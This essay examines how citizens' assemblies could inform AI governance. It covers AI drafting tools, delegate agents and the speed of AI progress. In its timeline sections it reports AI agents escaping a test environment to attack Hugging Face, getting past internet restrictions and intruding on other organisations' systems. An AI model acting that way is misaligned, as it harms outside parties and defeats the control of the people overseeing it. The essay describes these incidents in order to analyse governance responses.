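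Demos compared small groups that had a trained facilitator with groups that largely ran themselves, using automatic prompts for people who had not spoken. In the self-run sessions, between 83% and 93% of members felt able to contribute, and the groups improved with practice. But some sat in silence, and one member noticed that two others "hardly said a word", apparently out of nervousness. Several people found the self-run sessions too long, though they lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. Average satisfaction can be high even when a few quiet people don't contribute, and they may be the only ones who know about a particular harm.

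Camden also gave up some of the fairness of a postal lottery. It invited 50 people from the nearly 800 who had answered the open survey and volunteered to take part further. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents were women, and residents who never saw an advertisement had no chance of selection. Stratification made the panel broadly representative on the traits the council measured, but only 41 of the 50 took part and 30 returned for the last phase. The share of Asian members fell from 17% to 13% between the panel's two phases. The Belgian panel on AI lost three of its 60 members. Camden's process lasted longer, so the online format may not be the main cause of its higher dropout. Some members could take part only because it was online.

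The council was also closely involved in the process. Its officers helped to facilitate, and the politician responsible for social care chaired the group that reviewed the content. The panel's final expectations received between 83% and 97% support, with headings such as "Act Respectfully & With Kindness" and "Fair & Sustainable Funding". As with the German assembly on democracy, broad wording makes near-unanimous support easier to reach.

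### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Camden's tools mostly collected and ranked ideas. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, writes the joint text. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public reasoning. It consists of two language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and a voting rule. The experiments worked as follows:

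1. Each member of a group of up to five wrote a short opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model wrote many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. The other model predicted how each member would rank the statements, based on what that person had written.
4. The voting rule treated the predicted rankings as ballots and picked the leading statements.
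5. Members ranked these statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
6. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way, and members ranked those too.
7. Members chose between the original winner and the revised one.

Each question took about 15 minutes. The system wrote statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes, and members preferred the system's statements. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the results held in a sample that matched the UK population. The statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers after the first round, but gave the minority more weight than its share of the group after the criticisms.

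In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the system. Several of them built it, so they have no obvious reason to underrate it. They point out that it handles only part of deliberation. It doesn't gather evidence or manage a live conversation, and participants in the experiments never spoke to one another. People may be franker in private, but they get little chance to build trust or learn how a policy would affect others.

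A drafting tool would therefore save little time. Drafting and voting took the Belgian panel one weekend out of three, and even with a perfect tool it would still have needed recruitment, witnesses and most of the discussion. The tool would be more useful to a commissioner who wanted several panels on the same question, since it could cheaply produce comparable texts from all of them. But panels that used the same model would share its faults, just as the two English juries on AI shared briefing materials.

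Some of those faults could be hard to see. The model may wrongly predict the rankings of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and it would then cast the wrong ballots for them. People over 65 were underrepresented in its training data. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing members the predictions so that they can correct them, which would restore some control but take members' time. They also note that people who learn how the system works could misstate their opinions to sway the result, a problem nobody has yet studied properly in this setting.

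### Does drafting for agreement produce weaker recommendations?

The voting rule largely determines whether a system that looks for statements everyone can endorse will produce moderate recommendations. Suppose five people rate three statements about a council's use of AI on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Statement | Three members | Two members | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Never let AI assess benefit claims | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
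| B: Use AI with care | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C: Let AI assess every claim | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 2 |

B wins if the rule is to choose the highest average, or to please the least satisfied member. But the Habermas Machine used the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and picks any statement that beats all the others. Three of the five members prefer A to both B and C, so A wins, although the other two strongly dislike it. If each camp had two members and the fifth, in the middle, preferred B, B would beat either rival by three votes to two. The method favours the middle when no camp has a majority, but it can choose a bold statement when one does.

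But the voting rule can only choose among the statements it receives. If the first model writes 32 versions of "use AI with care", no rule can choose statement A. The 2024 system had no special mechanism to ensure the candidates covered the full range of opinion. Its designers found its statements informative in small groups, but Tessler and colleagues warn that drafting for endorsement in large groups might lead to short, bland statements.

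One proposal is to handle large groups in layers. A thousand people would form 100 tables of ten, and an AI system would write a statement for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time until one was left. People could inspect the text at every level, which would make the process easier to check. But if one person at each table fears the same serious harm and every table's statement leaves it out, a concern shared by 100 people disappears at the first step. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes the same weakness in AI summaries, which tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are.

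Nobody seems to have measured whether AI drafting moves recommendations closer to existing policy. The experiments measured endorsement and division within groups instead. To test this, researchers could give the same opinions to human and AI drafters and have independent judges rate how far each text departs from current policy. In the meantime, members could have an AI draft stronger and weaker versions of each proposal, with the main objection to each, and then vote on the versions. In a layered process, groups should pass the objections up with the statements.

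### Sending an agent instead

"Pluralistic agents" would discuss a question in people's place. An AI agent interviews each person and then represents them in a text discussion with other people's agents, while a separate AI system drafts the policy. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this at Google DeepMind, first with simulated people and then with 746 Americans recruited online.

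The simulations began with 1,000 discussions of how to govern swarms of AI agents. All of them ended as early as possible, because the agents already agreed and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the wording. This supports the worry about bland text. The researchers then switched to a task in which agents had to divide a budget among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another. Commissioners could also give human members tasks that force such trade-offs.

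In the main experiment, each of the 746 participants tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety, in random order. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an agent to one, and gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

The paper reports that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% is the most favourable of three possible figures for satisfaction. It matches the results of a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, in which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single system and direct participation scored 0.38 above it. When participants compared the three processes side by side, the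 figures were 0.33 and 0.57, so agents closed about 58% of the gap. Based on ratings given during the discussions, they closed only 40%. The difference in perceived fairness between sending an agent and taking part was not statistically significant.

In this experiment, "direct participation" meant joining a discussion whose other four members were AI agents playing imaginary people, so no participant talked to another human. When asked whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other people, participants split evenly, but they had tried an agent and could only imagine the discussion. The results therefore don't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly.

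Agents also create a new kind of inequality. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, the researchers randomly varied each agent's instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what the agent's person wanted. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on one company's model rather than another's also had more influence. Telling agents to argue more logically made no significant difference.

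A facilitator can hold back talkative and stubborn members, but with agents, people who know what instructions to write or can pay for a better model could have an advantage. In the human experiment, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Organisers could give every agent the same model, the same instructions on style and a fixed number of messages. Anthis and colleagues suggest limits on speaking, but nobody has tested whether such limits would work.

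The companies that build the models could influence the agenda too. The researchers dropped 53 of their 6,000 planned simulations because models refused to discuss biological research. That is under 1%, but an assembly on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon might lose much more of its discussion.

A person who sends an agent also misses most of the learning, although the measured difference was small. Participants' own budget choices shifted by an average of 13.9 percentage points when they used an agent and 15.4 points when they took part themselves. This may be because the process was short and participants had no witnesses to question. The difference could be much larger over several days of evidence, and Lafont's complaint about blind deference would then apply to the participants as well as the public.

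Anthis and colleagues argue that agents could be useful where people cannot take part directly, for example when a decision depends on a company's confidential information. Assemblies do have this gap, but blind deference would also be hardest to avoid in such cases, because people could not check what their agents had seen. Trained citizens bound by a duty of confidentiality would be slower, but they could at least tell others whether they found the evidence convincing.

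### Tools that help members and tools that replace them

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, offer a way to sort these tools. They borrow a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer. A complementary tool strengthens a human ability, as practice with an abacus can improve mental arithmetic. A competitive tool does the work instead, as a calculator does, and the ability may weaken. They apply this to seven abilities that they think deliberation exercises, including these five:

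| Ability | Competitive use of AI | Complementary use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Weighs the arguments for members | Turns a dense briefing into a podcast or video |
| Dialogue | Exchanges arguments in members' place | Provides live captions and translation |
| Sharing feelings and tolerating conflict | Writes a consensus without members meeting | Points out a strong objection that the group has passed over |
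| Collaboration | Tells members what they said | Gives them a first summary, checked by a facilitator, to revise together |
| Facilitation | Decides who speaks and for how long | Transcribes, so that the facilitator can watch the group |

On this view, pluralistic agents are competitive, and so is the Habermas Machine when its users never meet. It could be complementary if members first discussed the question for several days and then criticized its draft. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that whether a tool is competitive or complementary depends on context.

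Training an assembly's members may matter even to a minister who wants only good advice from it. Chwalisz and colleagues think a recommendation is more trustworthy when members have exercised their own judgement, but they present this as a hypothesis and leave measuring it to future research. Even without that evidence, members who have not thought through a subject themselves are less able to notice what an AI draft has left out.

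Complementary tools also tend to save time in the stage where there is most to save, the weeks of work before and between sessions, by helping to translate papers, sort members' questions for experts and prepare summaries. Competitive tools mostly replace the discussion, which takes the fewest days and does the most to justify the result. They may save more money, since facilitators are expensive, but Camden's experience suggests that organisers should not count on those savings yet.

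A commissioner with a standing staff, a reserve of volunteers and an up-to-date briefing might need only two weeks to prepare for a new question. Meetings usually take another six or seven weeks, so it could have recommendations in about nine weeks without giving up the lottery, the witnesses or the human discussion. No assembly described here has done this, and the estimate assumes that the remit is ready on the first day. The commissioner would also have to reply quickly, because a faster assembly would gain little if the reply took 16 months.

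## Which decisions about AI can wait for an assembly?

Even an assembly that reported in nine weeks, which would be remarkably quick, would be too slow for some decisions about AI. Others could wait a year without much harm. A commissioner has to work out which kind of decision it faces before it writes a remit.

### How far AI moves during an assembly

A careful assembly takes five to six months from commission to final vote. If the report and a prompt reply take another three, about nine months pass before anything changes.

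METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), this length doubles roughly every four months. If it doubles every *d* months, then over *T* months it grows by a factor of

*2^(T/d)*

| Process | Months | Growth in task length if *d* = 4 |
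|---|---|---|
| Nine-week assembly with a standing staff | 2 | 1.4 times |
| Careful assembly, up to the final vote | 6 | 2.8 times |
| The same assembly, with report and reply | 9 | 4.8 times |
| Grenoble climate convention | 27 | Over 100 times |

If AI systems could manage one-hour tasks when the commissioner started work, they could therefore manage tasks of nearly five hours by the time of the reply. This result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024, which would mean about eightfold growth in nine months. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was about seven months, which would mean only 2.4-fold growth.

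A system that can do longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous. One that can work for five hours may be no more harmful than one that can work for one hour, or much more harmful if the extra time lets it finish a cyberattack. But what assembly members learn about AI's abilities on their first weekend may be out of date by their last.

### Seven weeks in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Common Dreams reports that the attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm. Suppose a government had ordered an assembly on 16 July, the day Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The table compares two possible calendars for that assembly with the actual events. The dates of the events come mainly from OpenAI's incident report and its *Path to Astra*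 (2026).

| Date | Event | Ordinary assembly | Nine-week assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | – | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Work on the remit begins | Preparation begins |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Still on the remit | Third week of meetings |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Still on the remit | Fourth week of meetings |
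| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | Still on the remit | Fifth week of meetings |
| 17 September | – | Lottery begins | Final vote |
| Early January 2027 | – | Final vote | – |

OpenAI stopped and restarted runs before an ordinary assembly would have had a question to answer. Even the nine-week assembly would have been only about halfway through its meetings when the largest run restarted.

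The investigators also took six weeks after the attack to publish their reports, so no group of citizens could have properly examined what went wrong much sooner. A panel that started in September would have been too late to advise on the restart, but it could have asked whether OpenAI was right to go ahead with it two days after the reports came out.

More incidents followed. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September, after which OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that by mid-October agents from Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other organisations' systems. An assembly that voted in January on the Hugging Face attack alone would be advising on one incident among several. A recommendation about whom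 a company must tell when its agents break into somebody else's computers would apply to all of them.

### How long an answer lasts

An assembly's speed matters less than how soon its answer goes out of date. If an answer stays valid for *L* months after the commissioner asks for it, and the assembly takes *T* months to produce it, the commissioner can use the answer for *L* − *T* months.

Suppose a recommendation about a particular model holds for six months, until the company replaces the model, and a recommendation about reporting break-ins holds for five years. A nine-month assembly would deliver the first recommendation three months too late and the second with 51 months left. A process of about two months would give the first recommendation four months of use. It would add only seven months, or about 14%, to the second, which would hardly justify a worse assembly.

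Judgements about how much risk is acceptable, who should bear it and who must answer for it tend to last, because they depend more on what people care about than on what the latest system can do. The English juries of 2019 preferred accuracy to explanation in matching kidneys to patients, and that preference doesn't depend on which company builds the system. Similarly, Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, advises lawmakers to write rules about outcomes instead of features such as the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model.

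Values can change too, as they did in East Belgium over smartphones in schools. A recommendation can also last just because it is vague, like "use AI with care", but it is useful only if it rules something out. For example, "Tell the owner of any system your agents enter within 24 hours" mentions no model, and anyone can see whether a company has broken it.

### Four kinds of task

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum post from August 2026, separates four tasks that people tend to group together as "AI governance". The table applies them to the July attack.

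| Task | Question raised by the attack | Time available | Assembly's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating values | How much risk may a company's tests impose on outsiders? | Months or years | Answer it |
| Diagnosing an incident | How did the agents get out? | Hours to weeks | None |
| Choosing an emergency response | What should stop, and when may it restart? | Hours to weeks | Set limits beforehand |
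| Reviewing conduct | Did OpenAI act properly? | Months | Answer it |

According to the post, assemblies should be kept out of diagnosis because there is too little time, the work needs specialised knowledge, and the details could help somebody cause further harm. In an emergency, officials also have to act before an assembly could meet. But an assembly convened earlier could have decided what officials may and may not do, which would let them act fast within those limits.

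This division is sensible, although the tasks overlap because investigators rely partly on values when they choose which harms to look for. An assembly could ask beforehand that every investigation check for harm to people outside the company, even though it can't tell investigators how the agents escaped.

Setting limits beforehand is harder than the post suggests, because nobody knows what the emergency will be. A rule that officials must take "reasonable steps" would allow almost anything, while a rule that all training must stop for 30 days might be far too strict for one incident and too lax for another. Limits on who can decide, and for how long, are easier to write in advance because they can apply to any emergency. For example, members could recommend that a regulator may halt a training run for two weeks on its own but needs a court's approval to extend the halt.

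The post also assumes that officials will be the ones responding. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI itself decided what to pause and when to restart. Limits set by an assembly would have constrained the company only if a law or contract had made them binding.

### Whether to release a dangerous model

Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. The company wants to sell it because the same ability helps defenders find their weak points before criminals do. Deciding whether to release it involves several of the four tasks.

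Expert testers have to find out what the model can do, which may take days or weeks. Long before such a model exists, citizens could say how much extra risk of attack they would accept in return for better defence, who should get access first, and who should pay if something goes wrong. A regulator or an independent evaluator would then decide whether the model meets the standard.

The hard part is turning the standard into a test. If members say that no release should make attacks on hospitals noticeably more likely, an evaluator might have the model attack a copy of a hospital network 100 times. The test will have to change often as models and defences improve, but the standard can stay the same. Whoever sets the pass mark still has a lot of power, since a limit of one successful attack in 100 could block a release that a limit of 20 in 100 would allow. A panel could review these choices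 once a year and say whether they match what members meant. It would not need to see the model's methods of attack, which removes most of the secrecy problem.

If a rival will release an equally capable model next month, holding this one back protects hospitals for only a month and denies defenders a useful tool. Members could say in advance what they would want in that case, but an expert would have to judge whether the rival's model was really coming, and the company would have a reason to exaggerate how likely that was.

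The case for waiting is strongest when nobody can undo the decision. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can switch the model off. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy for ever. Suppose each month of delay costs the public £20 million in lost benefits, so that six months cost £120 million, and a mistaken publication would do £2 billion of harm. Waiting for an assembly is then worthwhile if there is more than a 6% chance that it will prevent such a mistake:

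*£120 million / £2 billion = 6%*

If the company could instead withdraw the model after £100 million of harm, the delay would cost more than it could save. If a rival is about to publish similar weights, waiting is unlikely to prevent much harm in either case.

In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made a new technology wait for their judgement. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for combining the DNA of different species that summer. The city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, who held hearings for months. They approved the research with conditions, and their safeguards closely resembled those that scientists had drawn up at a conference in 1975.

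Observer credits the clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. They may have helped, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted the companies anyway. The board's members were also not chosen by lottery, and the board had an advantage that most assemblies on AI would lack. Harvard wanted to build in Cambridge, so the city could make it wait. A city can't delay a model that a company trains elsewhere and sells over the internet.

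### Reviewing an emergency that has already begun

The fourth task has a precedent in Britain. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the authorities used emergency legislation to collect and share more health data, with very little public consultation. Three citizens' juries considered these measures in spring 2021, about a year after the emergency began. *The power and promise of transparency* (Laverty, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports what researchers observed in the small-group discussions.

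Jurors wanted to know which organisations were handling the data, but so many were involved that this was hard to find out. They also wanted to know the political reasons for collecting more of it. The government had justified the measures by saying they benefited everyone, and Laverty and colleagues found that this left people little room to voice concerns and made some of them cynical.

The juries could not change the decision to start sharing data, but the pandemic was still going on when they met, so their views could in principle have affected what happened next. A review of an AI company's emergency measures would likewise be more useful while the company was still deciding which to keep. The study examines how jurors talked about transparency and trust, and does not test whether such reviews make officials behave better in the next emergency.

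A review also needs records. If OpenAI's managers wrote down in August why they thought it was safe to restart, what they still didn't know and who disagreed, a panel could later compare those reasons with the evidence. Without such notes, members would have to rely on what the managers remembered, perhaps selectively, months later. Some records would contain trade secrets or details of security flaws, so perhaps only a few members could read them, and the rest would have to rely on their account.

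### Four proposals for larger assemblies

National and global proposals need a source of authority as well as a suitable question. Landemore and Tang want a global assembly to help set the pace of the most advanced AI. Landemore has also published a plan for worldwide consultation, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Frazier proposes a council that would choose rules for AI models in the United States. The oldest of the four proposals is Davies's set of options in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, a report based on interviews and workshops in mid-2024.

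| Proposal | Time to a first result | Source of authority | Need for secret information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang: global assembly | Probably a year or more | Trust among rival companies and governments | High, through evaluators |
| Landemore: three-stage consultation | Months for a draft, years for assemblies | Reputation and access to cooperation | Low |
| Frazier: council of 100 | Three months of briefing, then a choice | Federal contracts | Some, through test results |
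| Davies: global options | No AI assembly yet after two years | A link to an international body | Low |

Cost is unlikely to stop any of them. A global assembly of 150 people that cost five times as much per head as the French climate convention would come to about €30 million, a small sum for the governments and companies concerned. It is much harder to get them to act on the result.

### A witness to a shared slowdown

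In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed. Landemore and Tang argue that the race will continue anyway, because companies fear their rivals and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. They compare this to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone takes part, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare alone.

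Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. If a company thinks there is a probability *q* that all the others will slow down, it should do so too when

*4q > 3*, or *q* > 75%

If six companies decide independently, each would need to be about 94% sure that each of the other five will keep to the agreement in order to be 75% sure that all five will (0.944⁵ ≈ 0.75). So an agreement can fail even though every company wants it and thinks each of the others will probably keep to it.

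Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way to verify what everyone is doing and a witness all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but the companies would hire the evaluators and set the limits the evaluators check. Landemore and Tang doubt that this would reassure a rival, let alone a rival government. They intend their global assembly to be a witness that rivals could believe.

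The argument depends on the stag hunt being the right comparison. If racing while everyone else slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, each company does best by racing whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A credible witness would not solve it, because a company that knew its rivals were holding back would have even more to gain from racing. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead isn't worth much if it might ruin everyone, including the leader.

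Some of the people who would have to agree don't seem to see a stag hunt. Hendrix quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins", which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion article in Eunews by the campaign group Eumans, reports that Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and that China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering". Amodei himself wrote that companies in democracies can't slow down by more than America's lead over China. But Landemore and Tang note that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown. Companies may be in a stag hunt even if their governments are not, but an agreement among the companies could last only as long as the governments didn't interfere.

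It is also unclear what lay members would add to verification. They could not detect a secret training run, so they would depend on technical evaluators with access to confidential material. They could judge whether the evaluators were independent, whether the companies had answered their questions, and how much risk should trigger a slowdown. A Chinese official might find a panel with Chinese, American and Kenyan members more credible than a report by an American company's contractor, but nobody has tested this. The panel would also need to be permanent, because a slowdown has to be verified for as long as it lasts.

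### Starting with chatbots

Landemore first argued for letting randomly chosen citizens govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), written with Sorota and Tang. In her newer plan, from three years later, she says she would still prefer assemblies in as many countries as possible, ending in a global one, if there were a few years to spare. She no longer assumes there is that much time, so the plan has three stages.

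In the first stage, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months. In the second stage, people would discuss the draft online with one another, helped by AI facilitators. National assemblies, a global assembly and, where possible, referendums would follow, and could amend or replace the draft.

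There is some evidence that the earlier stages could work. According to Landemore, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for small online discussions about harassment in virtual reality. Both companies asked about their own products, though, which is easier for a company than asking who should govern it.

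Landemore admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy, because the people who use chatbots don't represent humanity. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 AI models, which found that their apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. But those corrections took a very long time, and she proposes her plan because there may be little time. If the third stage never happens, the only result will be a draft that companies' models wrote from their customers' answers.

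The first stage is also closer to a survey than to an assembly, because people would answer without hearing from witnesses or each other. It could be a reasonable source of questions for later stages, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how much risk to accept from a technology that most respondents have never studied.

Landemore compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She argues that countries would join because those that refused would lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips. This could put pressure on a country that depends on others for chips, but much less on the United States, which would have to help impose the penalty. Landemore accepts that none of this guarantees compliance and that many signatories violate the declaration every day.

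### A council with purchasing power

Frazier's council has a clearer source of authority. A hundred randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", each setting out values and rules for a company to train its model to follow. To win federal contracts, a company would have to train its model on one of the three. Companies could refuse, but Frazier expects few to give up such valuable contracts. He also thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same standard.

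Members would choose constitutions rather than write them. Texts could come from AI companies, research organisations, universities, and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, would test how models behaved under each one. If AI advanced so far that a constitution no longer worked, CAISI could recall the council and suggest amendments.

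This suits the four tasks well. The council would state values, and CAISI would do the technical work. The power to call members back matters because, at a four-month doubling time, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 64-fold during a single term. But CAISI would decide when to call them back, so a government that disliked the council could choose not to.

The council would also depend on what others gave it. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and the companies could submit many of the constitutions. If every constitution in the pool allowed AI systems to act without human approval, members could not choose one that forbade it. A constitution with 100,000 signatures might add that option if it passed CAISI's tests.

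Two-year terms would make recruitment harder. A full-time briefing would take about 60 working days. Paying 100 people £75 a day, the rate Involve recommends for a local assembly, would cost £450,000 before the council did anything. Even at that rate, few people with ordinary jobs could accept a place. A part-time briefing would attract more of them but take longer.

Contracts are a limited source of authority. A future president could drop the condition. A company could also sell one version of its model to the government and another to everybody else, which Frazier allows. A constitution describes how a model ought to behave, but the July attack shows that a model may behave quite differently, so somebody would have to keep testing models after the government buys them.

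Democracy Without Borders describes an older proposal, by Landemore and Tasioulas, to add a global citizens' assembly to OpenAI's appointed board or to replace the board members with one. This would give citizens direct power and perhaps access to confidential documents. But a board has to make decisions in days, including some of the emergency decisions that assemblies are least suited to make. An assembly would fit better if it set the board's limits and reviewed its conduct instead of replacing it.

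### Two years of global plans

Experience since 2024 suggests how long a global assembly can take to organise. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, list the next steps that came out of the options report. One was "institutional docking", or linking an assembly to an institution that can use its results. The others were to invest in deliberation on a large scale, create ways to learn from it and work with social movements.

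Supporters launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York in September 2024, with backing from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. It started with climate change, and Patel and Wilson expected it to turn to AI in early 2026. In September 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign the assembly supports, was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies on AI. Davies writes in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that the campaign aims to make public participation part of the structure of AI governance, starting with the United Nations' new Global Dialogue on the subject.

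The dialogue has moved slowly. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that six months of consultation and more than 1,500 written submissions preceded the dialogue's first session in July. In those submissions, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An assembly linked to the dialogue would therefore advise governments whose priorities differ from those of many people who want the assembly.

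UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who repeatedly called for human control of AI, is stepping down after ten years. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical. Landemore's plan names the UN as the natural convener of its final assembly. If the next Secretary-General has other priorities, the plan will need another convener, and finding one could add months.

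### When consultation helps whoever moves first

If a company can train and release models while an assembly meets, the assembly may only be able to approve or regret what the company has already done. According to Common Dreams, the ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon told Fox News that some people in the field think AI could begin creating much more powerful successors within six months. This is a second-hand report of some people's guess, but if they were right, an ordinary assembly would only just reach its final vote before that happened.

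A minister who doesn't want to regulate can also use a slow process as an excuse by announcing a national conversation, and a company that is earning money in the meantime has little reason to hurry it. Governments can learn from polls, without an assembly, that the public is worried. In five national polls in 2026, Hendrix found that between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly can help to decide what to give up for a slower pace, but a government that waits for one before doing anything is probably avoiding a decision.

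But legislatures can be slow too. Frazier complains that the US Congress has passed no law in response to the cyber capabilities of recent models, and he thinks the gap between AI development and government policy is growing. If a legislature would take two years to act, nine months of public deliberation during that time need not delay it.

Waiting for AI to settle down before asking the public could be a mistake. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* discusses Drago and Laine's argument that powerful people will have less reason to invest in the public once AI can do most work, much as rulers of oil states can ignore their citizens because their money comes from oil. The prediction is uncertain, but if it is right, companies and governments are more likely to honour an assembly's recommendations now than in ten years.

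An assembly's recommendations also need people to press for them after it ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on lotteries and deliberation, and too little on the lasting groups of citizens that shape how people act together. A trade union or a campaign can press a company for years and respond to a new incident within days. But such groups represent their own supporters, so they lack a considered public judgement to hold the company to, which an assembly could give them.

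A commissioner can reduce the risk of delay by deciding, before the lottery, what will happen until the assembly reports. It could keep temporary safety rules in force and limit what anyone can gain by stalling by setting a date on which it will decide with or without the recommendations. If companies may carry on as usual in the meantime, they gain from every postponed session, but if they have to hold back a risky release until the assembly votes, they have a reason to want it to finish on time, and opponents of the release have a reason to prolong it.
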